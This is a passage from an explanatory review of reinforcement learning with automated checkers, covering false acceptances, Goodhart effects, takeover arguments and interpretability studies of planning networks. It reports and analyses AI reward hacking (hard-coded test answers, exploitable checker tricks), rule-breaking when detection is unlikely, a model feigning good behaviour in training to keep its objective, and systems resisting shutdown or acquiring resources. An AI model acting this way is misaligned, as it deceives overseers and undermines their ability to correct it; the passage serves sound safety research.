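The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, but a/s stays the same. On the harder task, a million attempts include a correct answer 63% of the time, yet the system submits a correct answer only about 1% of the time. To cut the share of wrong answers to 1%, the developers would need a checker 10,000 times stricter, one that lets a wrong answer through about once in 100 million attempts.

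*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already shown that a checker's tendency to accept some wrong answers limits accuracy, however much computing power the user uses. With a penalty for submitting a wrong answer, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The example assumes that the rate of false acceptance stays the same, which may be optimistic. HumanEval is a set of programming problems whose original tests were fairly thin, and other researchers later added more thorough ones. Using the later tests as the truth, Iyengar found that the original ones accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to correct and their errors less obvious. With graders that give a numerical score, Iyengar could remove a similar effect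 by setting a separate pass mark for each model, but pass-or-fail tests have no pass mark to adjust. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that false acceptances were more common on harder mathematics benchmarks, and that a gap between automatic and human marking persisted however many solutions the model sampled.

Extra checkers help only if they make different mistakes. A third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. On those problems, taking the majority of nine judgements raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, where fewer of the errors were shared, the same procedure lowered that rate by a quarter.

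### Random mistakes and repeatable tricks

It might seem that training on the harder task could only teach errors, since 99% of what passes is wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show why this doesn't follow. They modelled GRPO with a checker that makes random mistakes, and found that the outcome depends on one number:

J = share of correct answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass

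If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually die out, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down. If J is zero, training makes no progress, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The researchers saw the same change at zero when they trained a small model to write Python and randomly corrupted its rewards. In the harder example J is almost 1, so their mathematical model predicts that training will eventually find the correct answers if it samples any.

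That prediction assumes that every wrong answer has the same small chance of passing. Suppose instead that all the wrong answers that pass use the same trick, which always works. The checker gives the trick and a real solution the same reward, so in a group of sixteen attempts with one pass, GRPO gives the passing attempt an advantage of +3.87 in either case. Rad and colleagues also show that when several methods pass equally well, GRPO converges on the one that was most common at the start. On the harder task, the trick starts 100 times more common than the solution, so training should converge on the trick.

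This is why an occasional random error in a checker matters less than a flaw that a model can exploit repeatedly. The flaw also has to come up often enough to affect training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that in a simplified model of training, wrong rewards for very improbable outputs hardly affect the result. The proof covers only a limited amount of training, and longer training requires the outputs to be exponentially rarer. They also prove that some errors help. Training can stall on mediocre answers that the model produces often, so wrongly giving those answers no credit can speed up learning.

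A trick that appears in one of every 10,000 attempts therefore poses little risk on problems the model already solves 5% of the time, because it would make up only about 0.2% of the answers that pass. The risk is greatest on problems at the edge of the model's ability, which are the ones developers most want it to learn.

### How hard selection pushes, and on what kind of error

Plenty of measures remain good measures after becoming targets, so the usual wording of Goodhart's law is too strong: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out conditions under which optimising a flawed score leads to good results and conditions under which it doesn't.

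They measure how far optimisation has moved a system by KL divergence, which compares the system's new distribution of outputs with its old one. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. For best-of-n, if no two answers tie, there is an exact formula:

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Each answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of answers that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n draws has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the best of n draws, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

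For n = 1,024, the formula gives 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits. (A nat is like a bit but uses natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) This is a little less than the 10 bits given by Yudkowsky's measure, because the best of 1,024 draws falls outside the top 1/1,024 about 37% of the time. A million draws give only 18.5 bits, so best-of-n never moves a system very far by this measure.

When developers train a model on human preferences, they often add a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, hoping that a model that stays close to it can't go badly wrong. Kwa and colleagues show that whether this works depends on how rare large errors in the score are. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Errors are light-tailed if large ones become rarer at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution. They are heavy-tailed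 if large ones become rarer more slowly, so that enormous errors occasionally occur.

If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a system can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence from its original behaviour and no improvement in true value. It behaves as before nearly all the time, but very occasionally produces an answer that mistakenly receives an enormous score. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence raises true value without limit.

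A calculation for best-of-n shows the same difference. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In one case, the errors follow the same distribution. In the other, one error in 100 exceeds 10, and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. The table gives the average true quality of the winning answer, in standard deviations above the average answer.

| Errors in the score | Best of 1,024 | Best of a million |
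|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.1 | under 0.01 |

When a check's errors are light-tailed, a top score most likely comes from a very good answer with a moderately favourable error, so selection keeps finding better answers. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a top score almost always comes from a single extreme error on an ordinary answer, so more search makes the result worse.

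Kwa and colleagues also sampled scores from two open reward models, the networks that predict human preferences. The scores looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This is only partly reassuring, because the good result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they think real errors are not. In their counterexample, a score is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the highest scores still go to overrated middling answers, and with enough selection the chosen answer is no better than average.

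A pass-or-fail check can't produce extreme scores, since a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. The damage is limited to the share of accepted answers that are wrong, though the harder task shows that nearly all of them can be wrong. Limiting the reward also has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses if its reward has a cap and a floor.

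### From unintended solutions to dangerous plans

Reinforcement learning and similar methods produced unintended solutions long before developers applied them to language models. In 2016 an agent OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game achieved a high score without finishing the course. A student also evolved programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, and one won by choosing squares so far away that its opponent crashed, apparently from running out of memory. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets its target as written in a way its designers didn't intend.

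These programs harmed nobody because they could only affect a game. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the same process becomes dangerous once a system can act in the world and search well enough to find plans its designers never considered. A powerful search for a plan that meets a formal criterion may return one that meets it in a radically unintended way.

Bostrom combined this with two more general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system needn't share human values. The second, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares this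 to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to refuel. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a philosophy paper that questions the second claim, describes Bostrom's extreme case of a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, which would have a reason to take over unlimited physical resources because more computers calculate more digits.

Byrnes, whose argument starts from the objective that somebody has to write in code, considers several replies:

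- A clever system would understand what its designers meant. Byrnes answers that it might, but that no step of the algorithm refers to what they meant, so the understanding wouldn't change what it pursues.
- Developers can fix bad behaviour when they see it. That has worked for game-playing programs, which don't know that the world exists and whose programmers always have the last move. A system that plans well in the real world would foresee the correction and plan around it.
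- A trained model could do the judging. Byrnes asks us to imagine paying a resourceful person to spend years getting high scores from a language-model judge. He expects that she would become very good at fooling it.

He accepts that a penalty for straying from familiar behaviour would help. But he thinks developers would relax it, because it would also block the new ideas they built the system to find. He thinks a safe method probably exists, though nobody has it yet. He largely exempts today's language models, but suspects that RLVR, to the extent that it matters, makes them more ruthless.

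Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, base their argument on what a system can do instead of how it was trained. MIRI's *The Problem*, posted to the forum LessWrong in August 2025, holds that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as behaving in a goal-directed way. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes but never stops trying to win. A long project in an unpredictable world needs the same persistence. A system with that persistence would treat people who get in its way as obstacles, along with attempts to switch it off or change its goal. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because almost any goal is less likely to be achieved if the system stops running.

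The weak point is the step from doing long tasks to seeking power. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a forum post, objects that MIRI replaces a specific fact with a vaguer one and then reasons from the vaguer one. Vets can prescribe medicines, and most people who can prescribe medicines can prescribe the diabetes drug Ozempic, but it would be a mistake to conclude that vets can. Likewise, a system that builds football stadiums has to plan, negotiate and deal with setbacks, so it looks goal-directed. Even if most conceivable goal-directed agents would eliminate anyone who threatened their plans, it doesn't follow that a stadium builder would, since people build stadiums without doing that.

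Some commenters replied that building a stadium is a task with an end, but that taking over the economy would help a system whose goal was to maximise a stadium's income for ever. Others pointed out that developers can't specify a stadium builder and instead get some system that behaved like one in training. The post's author answered that these replies assume the system has a dangerous kind of goal, which is what MIRI needed to show.

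The objection shows that competence at long tasks is not enough to make a system dangerous. It doesn't settle what a particular training method produces, which depends partly on the kind of target. A system can complete a target like "make these tests pass", but targets like "make this program faster" or "increase revenue" are open-ended, and a system pursuing one of them always has some use for more resources.

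### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

An agent can behave badly because the reward was wrong or because it learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. We can tell which happened by scoring the bad behaviour with the original check. If the behaviour gets full marks, the designers specified the reward badly. If it gets low marks, the agent has learned a goal that matched the reward in training but doesn't match it now, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

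If a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests, it can earn full marks by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. In that case, the reward was wrong. Even with a thorough and fair check, if the tests matched what the user wanted in every training task, the agent could have learned either to satisfy the user or to pass the tests. When a user later mentions that one test is mistaken, an agent that learned to pass the tests changes a correct program to fit the mistaken test, which a fair check would penalise.

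Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the rewards people specify often mix what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a marking scheme might give points for citing many sources because careful answers usually do. A model can then earn those points by citing many sources in a careless answer.

Training can produce the wrong goal because it only shows that a goal fits the training data, as in the maze where every door was red. Byrnes argues that for agents that plan, a penalty in the reward function that never came into play during training has no influence on what the agent pursues. For example, an agent that never deleted a user's files during training has learned nothing from the penalty for deleting them.

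A better check fixes a wrong reward but does nothing about a learned goal that already scored perfectly in training. For that, developers need more varied training or a way to find out what the network has learned. MIRI's researchers consider the problem of learned goals more basic, because they think developers are far from being able to give a very capable system any particular goal, even a flawed one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says a capable model could make this problem harder to notice. If it had its own objective and knew it was in training, it might behave well so that training would not change the objective.

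### Does reward become the goal?

Some older arguments for risk were based on the assumption that reinforcement learning produces a system that wants reward. Turner (2022) objected in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this misunderstands what reward does. In the algorithms he considered, reward changes the network's weights so that whatever computation led to it becomes more likely. The network does not need to represent reward or value it for this to happen.

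Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time, which was probably about rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because its training strengthened tendencies to put rubbish away, and pressing the button doesn't do that.

Turner rejects the usual reply that training selects for high reward and so should produce systems that seek reward. He argues that the same reasoning would prove that evolution made people who care only about spreading their genes. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, training selects just as strongly for wanting to reach the goal as for wanting reward.

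The objection covers policy-gradient methods, including PPO and GRPO, so it applies to the training that produced R1. It doesn't cover every kind of reinforcement learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports Gwern's argument against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also left two gaps that matter for language models. He allowed that a broad set of training tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is the one thing all the tasks share, and he had not analysed training that starts from a language model. He has since accepted that such models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about it. He still doubts that ordinary training will make reward their main goal. Experiments are now needed to determine whether trained models choose actions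 based on what they believe a grader rewards.

Premise 4 stands even if Turner is entirely right, because an agent that hard-codes test answers is pursuing a flawed target whether or not it cares about reward. Byrnes replies to such objections that an imperfect optimiser need not be benign. He also expects the learned goal to be closer to the reward than to the designer's intention. For example, if a system earns reward when its supervisor smiles, "make the supervisor smile" is easier to learn than "be kind" and matches the reward more closely. Turner's argument does undermine any direct inference from the reward function to the system's goal, including the inference that a well-written reward guarantees a good goal.

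### What a penalty teaches

Developers could try to make an imperfect target safer by penalising violations of rules, such as a rule against altering the tests. This works only as far as training detects the violations. Breaking a rule earns more on average than keeping it when

gain from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a forbidden shortcut raises a model's average reward by 0.3, and training detects one violation in five and deducts 1 point each time. The average penalty is 0.2, less than the 0.3 gain, so training reinforces the shortcut. If training detected two in five, the average penalty would be 0.4 and training would favour compliance. The model doesn't have to calculate any of this or care about reward, because the training updates depend on the net reward either way. Turner's objection therefore doesn't affect the argument.

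*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) concludes that a model which learns a rule only through penalties will break it when the gain outweighs the expected penalty. More checking only raises the gain needed. The training record also can't show whether a model always keeps the rule or keeps it only where violations are usually penalised, so this is another case in which two different goals fit the same data. The argument covers only penalties. A model may also have learned to respect the rule from human text or demonstrations, and the argument doesn't establish how well that respect would hold up against a reward for breaking the rule.

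By the inequality, a developer who can't detect more violations could raise the penalty instead. GRPO largely prevents this from working, because it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If seven of eight attempts earn 1 point and the other incurs a penalty for a violation, all eight advantages are the same whether the penalty is 1 point or 100. In groups with no detected violation, the size of the penalty has no effect at all. *TAP* (2026) describes a test with agents that could check whether an action was safe before taking it. With penalties four or eight times larger, the agents still rarely checked, and most episodes that contained a hazard ended in a violation.

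## Evidence from inside trained networks

A network that plans and one that acts on habit can behave the same way, so researchers have also looked for planning in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and output. They have found it most clearly in small networks that play games. They have also found some in language models, but it mostly reaches only a few words ahead.

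### Reading a plan and changing it

Probing is one of the two main methods researchers use. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict something from a network's activations, such as where the network will move ten steps later. If the probe does much better than one trained on the activations of an untrained network, the trained network's activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the model doesn't need a plan.

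In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Suppose some activations seem to mean "push this box left". If the researchers overwrite them with the pattern for "right" and the network then pushes the box right, the network was using those activations to choose its action.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used both methods on the same network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

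| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (100 is perfect) | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The interventions showed that only the box directions had much influence, though from the probes alone the network might seem to rely nearly as much on its plans for the agent's own movements as on its plans for the boxes. Many of the failed interventions called for pushes that would have ruined the level. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without ruining the level, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%.

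### How a Sokoban agent finds a route

This network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its activations over to the next move. Its designers gave it no search procedure or simulator of the game, and trained it with reinforcement learning. As in RLVR, a program calculated the reward: 10 points for solving a level, 1 point for each box placed on a target, and minus 0.1 points for every step.

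In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to read from the agent's activations whether a box would leave each square, and in which direction. These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They then designed levels with a short route and a long one, changed the activations to represent "never" along the short route, and added the direction of the first step of the long one. When they did this in the last layer for the route the agent itself walked, it took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of the same size. For routes along which the agent pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

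In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the method from the network's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 "channels", each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Fifty-nine of the channels hold routes.

1. **Representing a route.** In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. A route that goes down twice and then right twice appears as two high numbers in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Separate long-term channels hold pushes more than about ten moves away, so two boxes can use the same square at different times.
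2. **Starting.** When the network sees the board, it marks a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading towards each target.
3. **Extending.** Small blocks of weights, called kernels, copy a high number to the next square in the same direction. Weaker ones pass it to a channel for another direction, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. They grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.
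4. **Pruning.** Walls produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along a route that has hit a wall, which erases its last few steps and lets another route grow.
5. **Choosing.** Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher number survives.

The researchers tested these steps by interfering with them. Clearing the stored contents of the 59 route channels at every step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. When they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. In another level they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They also found the main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

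The researchers have not explained what makes the network switch from one box to another, or why moving an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes its route.

### What extra time changes

If the agent has to stand still at the start of a level, the network keeps computing and its routes get longer and more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that six steps of standing still raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels the agent solved only with this extra time, it would otherwise have pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

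The agent had also learned to give itself more time to compute. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the agent made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. So most of the circling let the agent continue its computation, much as longer responses let R1-Zero reason further.

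This is relevant to Vendrov's argument that training on a fixed computing budget favours a better first guess over a search. The Sokoban network gets only nine layers of computation per move, but it learned to continue a search over several moves.

### An objective that differs from the reward

The 2024 paper reported with low confidence that the network did not search in the full sense, because its authors could not find values attached to competing plans. The 2025 paper revised this conclusion. The numbers in the route channels describe a route and also act as a rough score for it. Targets raise the numbers, walls lower them, and the network keeps the route with the highest score. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment, and that such systems can therefore exist.

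That description is fair if we read Hubinger and colleagues' definition loosely, because the network generates, compares and rejects options. But the definition requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, and this network's objective is spread across the weights that raise and lower those numbers.

The learned objective differs slightly from the reward. Training penalised every step, but the route channels do not record a route's length. The network normally prefers short routes only because they tend to connect first. The researchers showed this by starting it with two partly built routes, each two squares from completion. It chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. In normal levels the difference is harmless, and it would have been hard to notice from behaviour alone.

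### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate tree search. The network was trained to imitate the results of tree searches and picks a move in a single forward pass, so it is an amortised optimiser by construction. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network alone has also learned to look ahead.

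The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original board while replacing the activations for one square with those from the changed board. This had an unusually large effect for the square where the player's second move would land (the third move, counting the opponent's reply). Replacing that square's activations in a middle layer was enough, on average, to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

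They also found a component that carries information from the square of this later move back to the square of the first move. A probe predicted the later move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to an untrained network. But they tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied a chess network on 609 puzzles, each with two first moves that were about equally good. Disrupting the activations for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we'd expect if it compares the two lines. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh, but could not rule out that all this was sophisticated pattern matching.

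Leela's network can find the right move by looking ahead and then override it out of a learned preference for safer moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer would have chosen. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. All the signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the last layers usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers shifted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Finding search inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network will act on the results, and a network may be able to solve problems that it appears to fail.

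### Language models that choose a rhyme in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model. They gave it a line of verse that ended with "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line about a "starving rabbit". Before it wrote the first word of that line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. Suppressing these and inserting "green", which the researchers had found in another poem, changed the ending, but only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the ending, producing a line about a "powerful habit".

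"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planned words in about half the poems examined, and satisfying explanations from its method for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The study therefore shows that a language model can plan a line of verse, but not how often it does.

Two later studies tested more models and came to different conclusions. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called this kind of planning universal. When they shifted the activations at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme, one model ended its second line with "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to complete what was left. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the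 earlier words in the second line had at least partly led up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a stricter test on the Qwen-3 family. They also steered models towards a new rhyme and found that the middle of the line changed. But when they cut off the last word, a steered model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones, so the changes had not made the rhyme easier to reach. In the larger models, they found some features that prepared for a short phrase, such as "in the night". That may explain the disagreement, because a few words of preparation would be enough to beat chance in Maar and colleagues' test.

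Planning one or two words ahead is better established. To describe someone who handles financial records as "an accountant", a model has to anticipate the noun when it chooses "an". Among the Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters did this reliably, and the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the successful models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features helped the models that had failed.

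### Optimisation within a prompt

A network can also optimise something other than its actions. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) proposed that training on next-token prediction teaches a transformer to fit a small model to its prompt by gradient descent as it processes the text, while its own weights stay fixed.

For example, suppose the prompt is 10, 8, 6.4 and the small model assumes that each number is some multiple *w* of the one before. Gradient descent on the squared error changes *w* at each step by

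step size × Σ (previous number) × (next number − *w* × previous number)

Starting from *w* = 0 with a step size of 0.005, the first step raises *w* to 0.005 × (10 × 8 + 8 × 6.4) = 0.656, and the second raises it to 0.774. The true multiple is 0.8. The predicted next number is then 0.774 × 6.4, or about 4.95, and the right answer is 5.12. If each layer of a network carried out one such step, a deeper network would predict better.

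Von Oswald and colleagues showed that simplified transformers can in theory do this. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training a one-layer version produces gradient descent under certain conditions on the data, but generally not otherwise. This is optimisation in the internal sense, with an explicit error to reduce. But the error concerns only the next item in the sequence, so this is much weaker evidence about dangerous goals than the Sokoban agent is.

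### Internal search or written search?

Reasoning models such as R1 are much larger, and they could search in their written reasoning, in their activations, or in both.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures how much planning a model can do in a single forward pass, without writing anything down. In its task, several paths lead out from the centre of a graph. The model is given the connections and the end point of one path, and has to choose the right first step. No rule of thumb helps, so it has to trace the whole path. Models from small transformers to pretrained language models learned to plan further ahead than earlier work had suggested, but still fell well short of what the architecture allows. Saparov and colleagues had already trained small networks on a mix of easy and harder cases, and those networks traced at least 15 steps almost perfectly. So a transformer can plan quite far in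 one pass, but ordinary training doesn't usually teach it to.

This suggests that long searches happen mainly in the written text. But the text isn't a complete record. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged a model towards a wrong answer and it then wrote reasoning that led to that answer, so something had favoured the answer before the reasoning began. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden activations usually explain a model's reasoning better than its text does. It concedes that for problems that need a lot of search, the extra computation may matter more than where it takes place.

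Developers can also train models to do more of their reasoning internally. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes a system called COCONUT that reasons in vectors instead of words. One vector can represent several lines of reasoning, so the system can explore them in parallel, like a breadth-first search. This shows that a language model can learn to hold alternatives internally, but only after training designed for this form of reasoning, so it isn't evidence that a model like R1 does the same.

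### Can these planners take a new goal?

General-purpose search would accept new goals, but the Sokoban agent accepts them only in the narrow sense that it reads the positions of the targets from the board. Bush and colleagues found that the agent still formed plans in levels with extra boxes, or with walls that appeared and disappeared. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layers, which only fitted the original board size, and the rest of the network then solved some levels three to four times larger. But it failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board was wider than 15 squares, however much computing time it had. The high activations that mark a route faded with distance. Strengthening the relevant weights by a fifth let the network solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide.

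So the agent has a method that carries over to new boards, within limits set by the boards it trained on. This is partly due to its architecture, which applies the same weights at every square. Without this feature, a network might have learned something less reusable. All these boards also have the same kind of goal, and the agent's input has no way to specify a different one, such as keeping the boxes off the targets. Researchers can force the agent onto a worse route by changing its activations, but when they stop, it usually forms a better plan and returns to its original aim.

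Leela's look-ahead is more specialised. Cruz found one component that matters most when checkmate is near and another that matters more when it isn't. He suggests testing the network on chess with slightly altered rules, which would help distinguish a general method from stored patterns.

Language models can take new goals from a prompt. But Hanna and Ameisen found that the models use different mechanisms to choose "an" and to complete a rhyme, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. This counts against johnswentworth's prediction that varied training would produce one reusable search procedure, at least for models of up to 14 billion parameters that plan without written reasoning.

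They suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to anticipate "accountant" and favours "a", the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway, and the model continues from there. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide this correction, so the pressure to plan may be greater. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's internal planning before and after reinforcement learning.

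## Training experiments: what reinforcement learning adds and how far it transfers

Few researchers have compared a model's internal planning before and after reinforcement learning, but many have compared what the model can do. Their experiments show how much this training adds to a base model, and whether the gains carry over to tasks unlike those in training. Nearly all the experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion.

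### What repeated attempts reveal

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its coverage of that problem with k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and its coverage of a set of problems is the average. With one attempt, this is ordinary accuracy. With hundreds, it mostly counts the problems that the model can solve at all, because even a 2% chance per attempt becomes a 99% chance over 256 attempts.

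Training can move accuracy and coverage in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training raises the first figure to 95% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | 16% | 48% |
| Coverage with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 61% |

Anyone who needs an answer on the first attempt would prefer the trained model, but it has almost lost the ability to solve problem B.

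In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models when they compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 attempts kept falling.

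A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. In a set of school word problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and it gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, since a program has to pass every test.

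Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit. They also measured how improbable the trained model's solutions were under the base model (their perplexity), and found that they resembled text the base model was already likely to produce. But this test covered only two problems and averaged over every token. In a 2,000-token solution, a single step that the base model would take once in a million attempts raises perplexity by only about 0.7%, so the test could easily miss it.

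Verma repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model on 30 problems. First-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while the number of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19, which could be chance. The more informative result is that the ten problems the base model never solved stayed unsolved, which led Verma to cancel a longer training run. The experiment is small, and Verma calls it decisive only for the training recipe used.

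### Falling coverage can hide new abilities

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a drop in total coverage doesn't show that a model learned nothing new. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the success rate is probably near one in eight, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't raise its coverage, but it can make the model rely on fewer approaches.

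In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters trained for 20 passes through the same mathematics problems. The last 15 passes barely improved its first-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks, from 37.3% to 37.7%, and reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although the model lost more problems than it gained. These gains are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time will fail all of 256 attempts about 60% of the time. A second batch of attempts from the unchanged base model would therefore also have solved some of these problems. A better test was to train only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which raised coverage above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model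 could learn from these problems because a wrong answer scored −1, so training could push it away from approaches that had failed.

Standard GRPO can't do this, because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this with a few worked solutions. They let each model try every problem up to 256 times to find the ones at the edge of its ability and just beyond. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of those problems and went back to reinforcement learning. They ran this whole process three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RLVR lowered average coverage with 256 attempts by 0.5 points, while this method raised it by 9.8. Twenty solutions is very few, so reinforcement learning probably produced much of the gain,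 but it needed imitation to get started.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses will fall mainly on borderline problems, where the base model only occasionally takes the right approach. If it does so in 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success, and training can settle on a wrong approach before the right one appears.

### Twenty steps in a row

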